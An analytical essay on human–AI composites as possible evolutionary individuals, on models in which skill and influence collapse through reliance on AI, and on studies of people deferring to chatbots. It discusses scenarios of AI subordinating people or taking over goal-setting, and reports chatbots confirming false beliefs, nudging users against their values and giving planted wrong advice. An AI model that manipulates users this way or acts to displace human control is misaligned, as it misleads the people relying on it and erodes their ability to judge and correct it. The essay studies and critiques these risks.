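The inherited route is the strongest candidate for meeting Lewontin's conditions, but it requires that what a child receives from its parents stay much the same until the child has children. Rainey says that people and their gut microbes would evolve as units if babies got microbes only from their mothers and acquired no others later. Phones fall far short of this because they take in new software all the time, most of it from companies rather than parents.

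Suppose updates replace 20% of an assistant's remaining inherited settings each year with the maker's defaults. After 25 years, when the child might be passing the assistant on, only 0.4% of what the parents handed down would be left. At 5% a year, 28% would be left. A law could ban the updates, but families who broke it would then have better assistants than families who obeyed.

Human generations are also long. If an assistant raised a family's number of children by 10%, passed perfectly from one parent to every child and never spread in any other way, it would take about 25 generations, or more than 600 years, to go from 1% of families to 10%. A company could install the same feature on every phone within weeks. So for a long time, commercial decisions and imitation would probably shape assistants much more than births would.

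No human-AI composite today reproduces in more than a rudimentary way. Biologists have debated a similar question about animals and their microbes. *The relativity of Darwinian populations and the ecology of endosymbiosis* argues that a host and a microbe that interact closely but don't reproduce as a whole are not a unit of selection, however much each affects the other. By that standard, even a person who can't get through the day without a chatbot does not form one evolutionary individual with it.

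Rainey's 2026 paper does not predict that the transition will happen, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026). The subject is on the programme of a workshop in Plön in November 2026. ProSocial World's *Evolving AI* announces another meeting, at Harvard from 8 to 10 October, that starts from the stronger premise that AI can already be seen as a major evolutionary transition.

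### Firms that copy themselves

Companies could avoid the problem of slow generations. They vary and compete but don't usually reproduce, because it is expensive to train people and rebuild an organisation somewhere else. Rainey suggests that AI could change this. If a portable AI system held a firm's routines, knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions, the firm's owners could copy the system to a new city and let it recruit staff there. The new firm would resemble its parent, and competition would favour the kinds of firm that left the most copies.

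Schönfeldt develops the same idea in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, which describes organisations where people and AI agents work together like colleagues. The agents can copy their own code and what they have learned, while people join through hiring and training. Organisations that don't earn enough can't make copies. The analysis is theoretical, and Schönfeldt calls the results preliminary.

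A courier company might use an AI system to set shifts and routes. One version of the system keeps drivers for years by giving them regular hours, while another works them hard and replaces them every few months. If the second version earns more and its owners copy it more often, its way of treating drivers will spread without anyone having to decide that the industry should work this way. If a new copy took a year to set up, a version with a 10% advantage could go from 1% of firms to 10% in about 25 years. Rainey expects such firms to select, train and keep people according to how well they comply with the system.

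The courier company is the closest example to AI using people, but it is a weak example of people and AI merging. A dividing cell passes its mitochondria to its daughter cells, whereas a copy of the company gets the software and then hires strangers. The drivers' children don't inherit places in the company, and a driver who quits can raise a family elsewhere. The company reproduces only its routines, which need drivers the way a hermit crab needs a shell. Selection could make those routines very good at getting work out of people without making the people part of a new individual.

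A chain that opens a new branch can be seen as reproducing or as growing, just as a strawberry plant that sends out runners can be seen as producing new plants or as one plant getting bigger. If head office controls every branch and can change them all overnight, growth seems the better description. Fast-food chains already copy detailed manuals from branch to branch, so AI may only make the copying cheaper and more complete.

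### Which part would be in charge

Whether people and AI form a new individual is a separate question from whether AI is in control. A person and an inherited assistant might form one individual in which the person is in charge and the assistant has a role like that of a mitochondrion in a cell. A ride-hailing app directs drivers but does not form an individual with them, because app and driver do not reproduce as a unit.

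Rainey argues that AI could come to control people, leaving them essential but subordinate, like mitochondria in a cell. Once selection acts on a composite of people and AI, it favours whatever arrangement leaves more descendants of the composite, regardless of where the parts came from. Control may therefore go to the part best placed to coordinate reproduction, development and the flow of information. That part could be the AI, even though people created it.

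Rainey and Hochberg's argument implies that subordination is possible, but they don't estimate how likely it is. Their comparison with the cell is also uneven. In the future they sketch, people provide reproduction and energy while AI acts as the informational hub. Mitochondria provide the cell's energy, but the nucleus holds most of the genes. People would therefore keep a role in reproduction that mitochondria lost, and could in principle refuse to have children or to pass the AI on. Individual refusals wouldn't achieve much, though, because only the human-AI pairs that complied would leave descendants. People would have to act collectively, for example by changing the law that required the AI to be copied.

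Hochberg, quoted by the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, says that such a transformation would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since in many past transitions the parts lost autonomy and more complex and stable forms emerged. But the stability of a whole is little evidence of how well its parts fare. Selection on human-AI pairs would favour a miserable person with five children over a contented one with none. People, presumably unlike mitochondria, would also have opinions about their position.

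If a true composite existed, it would also be odd to say that its AI part was using its human part. We don't say that the brain uses the liver for its own ends, because both serve the same body. It would be more natural to say that the composite used both, and the person could still object to being used.

### Whether individuality comes in degrees

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith gives reasons to doubt that whether the composite reproduces is the yes-or-no criterion a categorical account needs. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), he defines a Darwinian individual as any member of a population that can evolve by natural selection. He arranges such populations along a spectrum from paradigm cases to marginal ones, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

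Godfrey-Smith considers three features of things whose parts can themselves reproduce: how narrow a bottleneck each new generation passes through, how far some parts specialise in reproduction, and how well the parts work together as a whole. Unlike a buffalo herd, which scores low on all three, a human being scores high because each of us starts as a single cell, only eggs and sperm pass on our genes, and our organs can't do without one another.

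Many cases fall in between. Godfrey-Smith's textbook *Philosophy of Biology* describes sea anemones that form mat-like colonies, in which some members reproduce and "warriors" fight other colonies, but each anemone interacts only with those nearby. A person with an inherited assistant would also be a mixed case. The person passes through a one-cell bottleneck while the assistant is copied whole, and their cooperation could range from slight to very close.

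A sharp line that counted any heredity in the composite as enough would already include a child who gets a parent's old phone with the apps still on it. A stricter test would need a minimum amount of heredity or integration, which Lewontin's conditions don't specify. Rainey also requires that the AI belong to the system by which children develop and not merely to their surroundings, which might help but is also hard to apply. A tutor program that a child uses twice a week seems to be part of the surroundings, and one that taught the child to speak might not be, but many possible programs fall between them.

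*Two kinds of evolutionary individuals* draws a different line, between unions whose parts have a common interest only while circumstances keep them together and unions whose parts have one by necessity. The test is whether the parts can withdraw, at least at some stages. A mitochondrion, for example, can't leave the cell. People today can live without AI, but AI systems would stop running without people to power and repair them, so the union is necessary only for the AI. It could become necessary for both if people lost the ability to manage alone. But leaving can range from easy to ruinous before it becomes impossible, so this line also depends on something that varies by degree.

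Even the standard example, the origin of complex cells, may have had no clear moment of transition. According to the research institute IRB Barcelona, a study in *Nature* suggests that complex cells arose through millions of years of interactions among several kinds of microbe, rather than from a single encounter. However, one expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A Spanish study published in Nature reimagines the origin of our cells* says that widespread gene exchange could have left the same signals without any particular partnerships. A slow origin wouldn't make the result a matter of degree, because a mitochondrion is now plainly part of a cell and its free-living ancestor plainly wasn't. The biology fits a gradual change between two very different states better than a sudden one.

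### One lineage without one mind

A composite of people and AI that reproduced as a unit would not necessarily think as one. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) separates evolutionary individuals from cognitive individuals, which keep and revise a shared understanding of events. Many biological collectives evolve as units without anything like a shared mind, and a person and an AI could think together very closely without leaving joint descendants.

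Shi lists four signs of such integration, all of which come in degrees. Suppose a woman and an AI assistant have kept a record of her mother's illness.

- Each side constrains the other. Her memories change the record, and the record changes what she remembers.
- The shared account lasts beyond one conversation.
- She can draw on it for different purposes, such as planning a visit, explaining the diagnosis to her brother or making sense of her own feelings.
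- When something turns out to be wrong, the correction changes how both she and the assistant deal with later events.

From these and related features, Shi builds a scale of five levels. At the first, a person uses AI for separate tasks. At the second, the person relies on it to organise information, and at the third, the two have settled routines in which each responds to the other. At the fourth, what they do next depends on their shared history. The AI would be part of the person's thinking only at the fifth level, and Shi says nobody has established a case of this. Dependence alone doesn't move a system up the scale. Navigation software, for example, may become indispensable to a driver and still be an external aid.

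Researchers could test for the highest level by following people and their assistants over months. They would check whether what the assistant retrieves changes what the person later remembers, and whether the person and the assistant draw on the same account in unrelated tasks. They would also have to rule out simpler explanations, such as that the person has stopped remembering things because the assistant does it.

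However, Shi's fifth level also requires that the shared account fit the person's goals and that the person keep authorship and control. An AI that became part of someone's memory and then steered her towards goals she would reject could not reach this level, however closely the two were joined. Shi's scale therefore can't represent people in the position of mitochondria, because its definition of a shared mind includes human control.

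## How gradual change can produce a sharp transition

Most of the boundaries proposed so far depend on something that varies by degree. Small steps can still add up to a large difference, and some gradual processes also contain a real jump, as a little algebra can show.

### One more decision each day

Suppose a woman makes 1,000 kinds of decision, from what to cook to whether to move house, and hands one more of them to an AI each day. At the start she plainly runs her own life, and handing over one more decision doesn't seem enough to change that. But if it never is, she still runs her own life on day 1,000, when the AI decides everything, including whether she may take a decision back. The argument also works in reverse. On day 1,000 she plainly doesn't run her life, and if getting one decision back never changes that, she wasn't running it at the start either.

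This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap because the ancient version involved removing grains of sand from a heap one at a time. The two conclusions contradict each other, so something must be wrong with the assumption behind both, that one decision never makes the difference. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with it.

Timothy Williamson holds in *Vagueness* (1994) that the idea is false. On his view, there is a last day on which she runs her own life, perhaps day 612, but nobody can find out which day it is. The way people use the phrase "runs her own life" determines the day, but in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. Many philosophers find it hard to believe that such loose usage could pick out one day in 1,000.

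Kit Fine and others hold that on the days in the middle, the sentence "she runs her own life" is neither true nor false. There are many acceptable ways to make the phrase precise, each with its own last day, and a sentence is true only if it is true on all of them. "She runs her own life on day 5" is therefore true, and the same sentence about day 500 isn't. But "there is a last day on which she runs her own life" is also true, because each way of making the phrase precise has a last day, even though the day differs. Critics object that if there is a last day, it ought to be some particular day.

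On a theory of degrees of truth, the sentence starts out fully true and loses a thousandth of its truth with each decision. Each step of the argument is then 99.9% true, which explains why it seems convincing, but after 1,000 decisions the sentence is fully false. Such degrees look too precise, though, because it is hard to say what would make the sentence 61.2% true on a given day rather than 61.3%.

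On any of these theories, the woman's position on day 1,000 is very different from her position at the start, so gradual change doesn't show that there is no difference. But none of the theories implies that the facts change abruptly. Even if Williamson is right, day 613 differs from day 612 by only one decision. A gradient theorist can accept all of this, but a threshold theorist has to explain why the facts themselves would change abruptly.

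### Skill that runs down

A feedback loop could explain how gradual change produces a sharp transition. People who rely on an AI practise less, so they lose skill, which gives them more reason to rely on it. The following model illustrates the loop with numbers chosen for convenience rather than measured.

Skill, s, runs from 0 to 1 and changes over time according to

ds/dt = a[(1 − r) − s]

where r is reliance, measured as the share of tasks that the person hands to the AI, and a sets the speed. Skill drifts towards the share of tasks that the person still does. Someone who does everything ends up with a skill of 1, and someone who does half of the tasks ends up with 0.5. Reliance depends on how the AI compares with the person:

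r = 1/(1 + exp(−k(q − s)))

Here q is the AI's quality, on the same scale as skill, and k measures how sharply people switch to the better option. If the AI and the person are equally good, the person hands over half of the tasks. If the AI is better by 0.2, a person with k = 3 hands over 65% of tasks, and a person with k = 10 hands over 88%.

Skill stops changing when s = 1 − r, which rearranges to

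q = s + (1/k) ln((1 − s)/s)

The table shows where skill settles. For k = 10, the answer can depend on whether the AI has been getting better or worse.

| AI quality | Skill if k = 3 | Skill if k = 10 and quality has been rising | Skill if k = 10 and quality has been falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

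For k = 3, skill falls smoothly as the AI improves. For k = 10, skill stays high until the AI's quality reaches about 0.68, then drops almost to zero. Skill recovers only if the AI's quality falls below about 0.32.

If skill slips by 0.01, the AI looks slightly better by comparison, so reliance rises by k × r(1 − r) × 0.01, where k × r(1 − r) is the slope of the reliance curve. The person practises less by the same amount, which lowers the level that skill is heading towards. Each slip causes a smaller one and skill settles down if k × r(1 − r) is less than 1, but when it is more than 1, each slip causes a larger one and skill keeps falling, which produces the jump.

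The product r(1 − r) peaks at ¼, when the person hands over half of the tasks, so the multiplier never exceeds k/4. If k is below 4, the multiplier is always less than 1 and no jump is possible. If k is above 4, slips grow within a range of reliance, so skill cannot settle in that range and has to move to a level above or below it.

With k = 10, the multiplier equals 1 when reliance is 11% or 89%. Skill is then 0.89 or 0.11, and the formula gives an AI quality q of 0.68 or 0.32, respectively. When q is between 0.32 and 0.68, skill has two stable levels for the same AI. At q = 0.5, one person's skill can stay at 0.99 and another's at 0.01, depending only on their past.

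This is hysteresis, a change that is not undone when its cause returns to its earlier level. Once the person has lost their skill, lowering the AI's quality from 0.70 back to 0.60 makes no difference, because even the worse AI is far better than they are. AI systems seldom get worse, but q could fall because the price went up or an employer restricted access.

This kind of jump can take years. Suppose that skill halves in a year without practice, and that the AI's quality rises from 0.68 to 0.70 and stays there. Skill then takes about nine years to fall from 0.9 to 0.1, and the drop from 0.9 to 0.8 takes half of that time. Someone living through it would see several years of slow decline and might reasonably think it would level off.

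The person's dependence on the AI also jumps. Just before the collapse, losing the AI would not lower the quality of their work, because they do 90% of the tasks themselves and do them better than the AI would. Afterwards, losing the AI would lower it from 0.70 to almost zero. The quality of their work has also fallen from about 0.88 to 0.70, although the AI improved. None of this shows that the AI is using the person, since the model includes no goals and nobody who benefits.

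### What the jump depends on

The collapse begins while the AI, at 0.68, is still worse than the practised person, at 0.89, because in the formula for reliance people hand over some tasks even to a worse AI, perhaps because it is less effort. If people chose more carefully, switching more sharply to whichever was better, the collapse would come later but be harder to reverse. At k = 100, it comes at an AI quality of 0.94, and recovery comes at 0.06.

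The jump also requires reliance to respond to skill. If an employer fixed reliance at 40%, skill would settle at 0.6 however good the AI was, and there would be no loop. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, prove a similar result for a different model. In that model, skill has one stable level when the share of delegated tasks is fixed, but two when learners adjust the share according to whether they or the AI did better.

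The most doubtful assumption is that a skill decays to nothing when people rely on an AI for it. Suppose people who rely on it fully still keep a fraction f of the skill, because they learn from reading the AI's work or have to check it. The critical value of k then rises from 4 to 4/(1 − f). If people keep more than 60% of their skill, even k = 10 produces no jump. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites older meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculator use even improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. Researchers would need to measure whether generative AI has a similar effect, and the answer could differ between pupils who ask for hints and those who ask for answers.

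The model also assumes everyone is identical. If people differ in how sharply they switch, or in how good they think the AI is, their skills will collapse at different values of q. A national survey could then show only a gradual decline in average skill, even though each person's skill had dropped abruptly.

### Whether the jump survives in fuller models

Researchers who have published models of this loop agree more about the existence of two stable states than about what moves people from one to the other.

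*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) contains the model closest to the illustration. Each person in a population works either unaided or with AI, and tends to copy whoever is doing better. Skill follows the same equation as above, but AI-assisted work also loses value as more people use AI, because their output becomes more alike. This acts as a brake on adoption. Two stable states exist only if the loop through lost skill is stronger than the brake by at least a small margin, which depends on how often people switch at random. With the paper's parameter values, the population jumps to high adoption when the benefit of AI reaches 0.925, and jumps back only when the benefit drops to 0.325.

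That calculation assumes everyone has the average skill. When Frigerio and colleagues tracked each person separately, with skills adapting about as fast as people changed their way of working, the gap between the two points shrank to roughly 0.79 to 0.96. People who keep working unaided stay skilled, so they have less reason to switch than the average suggests. The jump disappears if people stick with their choice for long enough, which is about a year on the same numbers for a skill that halves in three months without practice. The population is then likely to split into highly skilled people who work alone and people who can do little without AI, so preventing a collective jump may not prevent a large loss of skill among some of the population.

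Frigerio and colleagues also found that making AI output more varied weakens the brake. The point of collapse hardly moves, but the point of recovery falls from 0.79 to 0.65.

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, by contrast, improving the AI does not remove the high-skill state unless the AI becomes perfect. But a better AI widens the range of starting points from which a learner ends up with low skill and heavy delegation. Beginners are the most exposed, because even modest delegation can lead them to that outcome. The sharp boundary therefore lies between learners with slightly different starting points, not at a particular quality of AI. Huang and Vishnoi present the model as a guide to the kinds of outcome possible and do not claim to have calibrated it to human behaviour.

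Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, finds boundaries of both degree and kind in a model of one user. The competent state disappears once a tool is available often enough, and that threshold depends on the person's earlier learning. With his parameters, someone who never learned the skill ends up without it when availability passes about 0.38 of its maximum, while a well-trained person keeps it until about 0.87. Training protects people only if they can work out how the tool does its job. A map lets its reader build a mental picture of the city, but satellite navigation hides the calculation and gives instructions, so in the model even an expert who relies on it loses the skill.

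*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) makes the boldest numerical claim. In its simulations, average human capability stays above 0.80 while the AI's capability is below 0.80, then falls to 0.59 when the AI reaches 0.85 and to 0.16 when it reaches 0.90. But when the equations are solved without random variation, the skilled state stays stable until the AI reaches 1. The threshold near 0.85 appears because random events in the simulations push people out of the skilled state early, so it depends on the amount of randomness. The model's match to data from education, medicine, navigation and aviation adds little support, because Park, Kim and Han fitted one forgetting rate to one observed decline in each field, which left no data to test the model.

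Park and colleagues measure AI capability by dividing an AI system's scores on four tests, including medical and bar exams, by those of human experts. GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 on this measure in March 2023. If the threshold in their model were right and the tests measured the ability to do the jobs, doctors and lawyers who use such systems should have been losing their skills since then. But exam scores are a poor measure of that ability, so the absence of a collapse in skills would not refute their model.

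Their claim that the loss is nearly irreversible is also stronger than their equation supports. They assume that relearning is slow for people who have little skill left to build on. But according to the equation, someone who lost all capability and then did every task unaided would take six to seven times as long to regain half of it as in the illustrative model, if the learning rates were equal. That could be a very long time for a skill that takes decades to learn, but it would be a few years of hard practice for one that takes months.

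Krakauer rates the evidence for his model's two stable states as moderate and indirect. The decisive experiment would make a tool more available and then less available to the same people, to see whether they behave the same way at each level of availability on the way down as on the way up.

### When the person becomes the instrument

Krakauer describes an "agentic reversal" in which the tool becomes the agent and the person its instrument. In his scheme, people and tools are the same kind of thing, each with a memory, a set of operations and a policy that includes the goal. The agent is whichever holds the policy. Suppose the goal is uncertain, as when someone wants a better career but doesn't know what would count as one. If the tool is at least as good as the person in memory and operations, and better at settling on a policy, the goal will be reached fastest when the tool holds the policy.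 Krakauer concludes that the person will tend to lose the role of setting goals and can't take it back because the tool's model is too large for them to learn.

Of these models, only this one has a transition in who directs whom, but its two main steps are weak. Even if the tool would reach the goal fastest, it doesn't follow that people would let it direct them. Many people choose their own careers badly and would still refuse to let anyone else choose. People also don't need to understand everything the tool knows to take back a goal. Shareholders can dismiss a chief executive whose job none of them could do. But they need a way to judge the results and somebody else to appoint, and a person who has relied on one AI for years might lack both. So whether the reversal is permanent depends on what alternatives remain, which Krakauer's argument about the size of the model doesn't cover.

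### When an AI would do better alone

A sharp threshold can also arise without a feedback loop. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) consider a person who combines their own evidence with an AI's recommendation. In their example, a doctor is making a diagnosis, and the AI may have used some of the same test results. A doctor who overlooks this will treat the AI's agreement as independent confirmation and count the shared evidence twice.

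The outcome depends on how precise the AI's information is and how much of it the doctor already has. Precision here is one divided by the variance of the errors. If the doctor's own information and general knowledge about patients each have a precision of 1, and two thirds of the AI's evidence overlaps with the doctor's, the formulas give these results.

| Precision of the AI | Best arrangement |
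|---|---|
| Below 0.67 | The doctor alone |
| From 0.67 to 1.11 | The doctor with the AI |
| Above 1.11 | The AI alone |

The middle range, which Amin and colleagues call complementarity, widens as the overlap shrinks and disappears when the overlap is more than 75%. At an overlap of 45%, assistance helps no matter how weak the AI is, and the AI does better alone only above a precision of 1.55.

The move from complementarity to automation happens at a precision of 1.11, where the assisted doctor and the AI make equally large errors on average. Just above that value the AI is only slightly better, so the switch causes no sudden change in accuracy. If the AI got worse again, the best arrangement would change back at the same value, so there is no hysteresis. The threshold exists because the doctor doesn't allow for the overlap. A doctor who did would always add something to the AI's judgement,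 and better training or a display that separated new evidence from old would raise the threshold.

A small difference in performance can still lead to a large change in practice. A hospital that hands a whole department's diagnoses to the AI as soon as it scores better alone behaves like someone with a very large k. The doctors then stop practising diagnosis, and the loop between skill and reliance begins. Amin and colleagues' model doesn't include this step, since they leave repeated interaction to future work, but it suggests how institutions could turn the crossing of two smooth curves into a sudden change that is hard to reverse.

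### Societies that need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) applies a similar idea to whole societies. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises its hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps as AI systems become more capable than human experts. Employers replace workers, and then managers, with AI. AI-generated material changes what people read and believe. Governments run on AI and work efficiently without much democratic participation. Eventually, institutions no longer serve human interests, and people can't in practice reverse the change.

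The public can lose influence without any AI seizing power. A state that collects most of its taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, and that reason weakens if it instead collects most of its taxes from companies that run on AI. As the public loses influence, it becomes less able to stop the next replacement of people by AI.

People in such a society would have lost control, but the economy wouldn't be using them, because, like the warehouse run entirely by robots, it wouldn't need their work. That may leave them worse off than the ride-hailing drivers, because refusing to work would give them no leverage.

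The process also has to become permanent, which needs a separate argument. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegation is not enough, because people may keep effective rights to decide, the option of replacing a system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Permanent disempowerment requires the loss of every realistic way back. Hysteresis makes recovery harder but does not rule it out. In the illustrative model, skill returns once the AI's quality drops below 0.32.

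Jedlička mainly objects that the feedback in these scenarios always makes things worse. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition, as if technology developed by its own logic and people merely adapted. In real societies, people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He borrows an image from Alex Roland's history of military technology, in which an invention is an open door and people decide whether to walk through it.

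Leaving out opposing forces most weakens the claim that many small losses will add up to an irreversible one. That claim requires the reinforcing loops to outweigh everything that opposes them, and a scenario without opposition can't show that they do. Strikes, lawsuits, elections and bans could slow the replacement of workers, or stop it in some countries and not in others. But the existence of these brakes doesn't show that they are strong enough. In the simpler version of Frigerio and colleagues' model, a brake a quarter as strong as the loop leaves the jump in place, and the jump disappears only when the brake reaches 98% of the loop's strength. Those figures don't measure real societies, but they show why both sides need estimates of strength, which Jedlička doesn't offer.

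The objection is much weaker against the claim that institutions serve people partly because they need them, and may even depend on that claim. Strikes work because employers need workers, and tax revolts work because states need revenue. If AI reduces those needs, it also weakens these forms of resistance. Votes and courts don't depend on people's labour in the same way, so some opposition could outlast people's economic usefulness. But resistance would probably be most effective early on, when the losses are still small and fewer people see a reason to resist.

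Jedlička describes another possible source of sharp change, a "social singularity", which is a break in social life that people bring about because they expect AI to reach some great threshold, whether or not it ever does. Similarly, in a bank run, a sound bank fails because its depositors expect it to fail and all withdraw their money. AI could improve smoothly for years, then provoke a sudden political reaction once enough people became convinced that they were about to lose control of it. The sharp change would be in how people responded to AI, and it could leave them with more control over it or less.

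## Evidence on whether people still judge for themselves

The models of lost skill and lost influence assume that people will let an AI judge for them once it seems good enough. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption by classifying chatbot conversations, giving people wrong advice and checking how well doctors work without their AI. Some of these studies measure reliance, a few measure dependence, and others look for signs that people would reject the result on reflection. Those signs matter most to anyone who complains of having been used.

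### A million and a half conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with the chatbot Claude in one week of December 2025. Both lead authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, at the time. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values.

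Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince them that the forest is only scrubland. It could also press them to put economic needs above the environment when they don't really hold that view. Or they could understand the facts and their own views but be short of time, so they ask the chatbot to write a public comment and submit one that misstates their position.

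Under this definition, deferring to someone or losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if it leads to one of these three results. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is no less empowered. The study is therefore mainly about whether people would endorse what they came to believe and do, and much less about dependence.

A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three counts. A conversation was rated severe if, for instance, the chatbot confirmed a delusion about a government plot, or the user handed over decisions in many areas of life.

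More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would meet it in every case except the severe ones.

About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) showed severe potential for false beliefs. The severe rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but still above one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

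Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message the chatbot wrote, then came back to say "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot. Most users who adopted a false belief went on believing it, so they saw nothing to regret. But regret is an imperfect sign that a message was inauthentic, because someone whose honest message ends in rejection may blame the chatbot that drafted it.

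To see how users rated such conversations, the team classified more than 500,000 others that users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more approval than average. So did those in which users had adopted a false belief, but those in which users had acted against their values got much less. A thumbs up therefore shows that a user was pleased at the time, but the user may still have been misled.

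Companies often train chatbots using a "preference model" that scores answers by how much people would like them. If that model rewarded disempowering answers, training could lead a chatbot to give them without anyone intending it. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 prompts written to elicit disempowering answers. Choosing the answers that the model scored highest did not change the share of disempowering ones by much.

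In the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't explain the whole increase. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but the rise took months. It's also possible that, as the models improved, fewer people rated conversations to complain about simple failures, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

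### Following wrong answers

Transcripts don't show what people would have decided with different advice. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, varied the advice in three experiments with 1,372 participants, using puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

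In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to the others.

| | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot available | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and correct | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident than people without it (77% against 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

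Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer as their own with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from offloading, in which people hand over a defined task, such as a sum, but stay in charge of the reasoning. Across the three experiments, when participants consulted the chatbot and its answer was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and in the remaining cases they rejected it but gave a wrong answer of their own.

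Because the wrong answers were chosen at random, the experiment is much like reversing a loan reviewer's advice. The gap between 71.0% and 31.5% means that, on balance, the chatbot's answer determined whether people were right on about 40% of the questions.

The chatbot's wrong answers did less harm than one might infer from the 79.8% figure. On questions where the chatbot was wrong, participants consulted it 52.8% of the time, so they adopted its wrong answer about 42% of the time overall, yet their accuracy was only 14 percentage points below that of people working alone. On balance, only about a third of the wrong answers they adopted replaced a right one. They would probably have made the rest of these mistakes unaided, because the chatbot gave the wrong answer that the puzzle was designed to make tempting.

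This also makes it hard to tell who surrendered. Someone who works through the puzzle, falls for the tempting answer and then sees the chatbot agree is counted as having surrendered, just like someone who copies the chatbot's answer without reading the question. To tell them apart, researchers would have to record each person's own answer before showing the chatbot's.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed slightly more of the correct answers, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback caused the improvement. If it was the feedback, the result may not apply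 widely, since someone who asks a chatbot whether to change jobs won't learn right away whether the advice was good.

Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports a broader claim by Shaw and Nave, that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Their experiments show a large influence on trick questions when a chatbot was one click away, which isn't enough to establish that claim. Shaw and Nave also call for studies outside the laboratory.

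### Giving up "I don't know"

The puzzles required an answer, but in ordinary life people can also decline to judge. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, who could decline to answer any question. They asked each participant six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose details that their AI model almost always got wrong.

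The table gives the average rate at which participants declined to answer. Where money was at stake, they gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Live AI, on request | 36% | 6% |
| Prepared wrong answers, on request | 44% | 3% |
| On request, with confidence ratings, no stakes | 17% | 1% |
| The same, with stakes | 21% | 2% |
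| On request, no stakes | 32% | 2% |
| The same, with a reminder of the stakes before each question | 41% | 8% |
| Advice shown automatically, no stakes | 35% | 1% |
| The same, with a reminder of the stakes before each question | 39% | 7% |

In the experiment with confidence ratings and no stakes, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76. Participants did a little better with money at stake, asking for advice on an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 and getting 17% right.

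Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. When a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, answering is the better choice for anyone who thinks they are more likely to be right than wrong. People with AI advice were on average quite confident, so answering was reasonable given what they believed. Their mistake was to trust the AI on a subject where it was unreliable, and nothing in the experiment warned them.

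Like Shaw and Nave, Marcoccia and colleagues found that people follow wrong advice and feel more confident as a result. But their work doesn't replicate Shaw and Nave's, because the questions and the outcome are different, and the experiment they describe as a replication repeats their own first one. The size of the effect also depends on the choice of questions. The newer AI models they tried often answered correctly, except on the hardest question.

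Both sets of experiments measure reliance over a single short session. They provide little evidence about whether people would endorse the outcome, because the colour of a film costume bears on hardly anyone's values.

### Opinions and donations

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. They gave some of them a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and was set to favour one side. Its suggestions shifted both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

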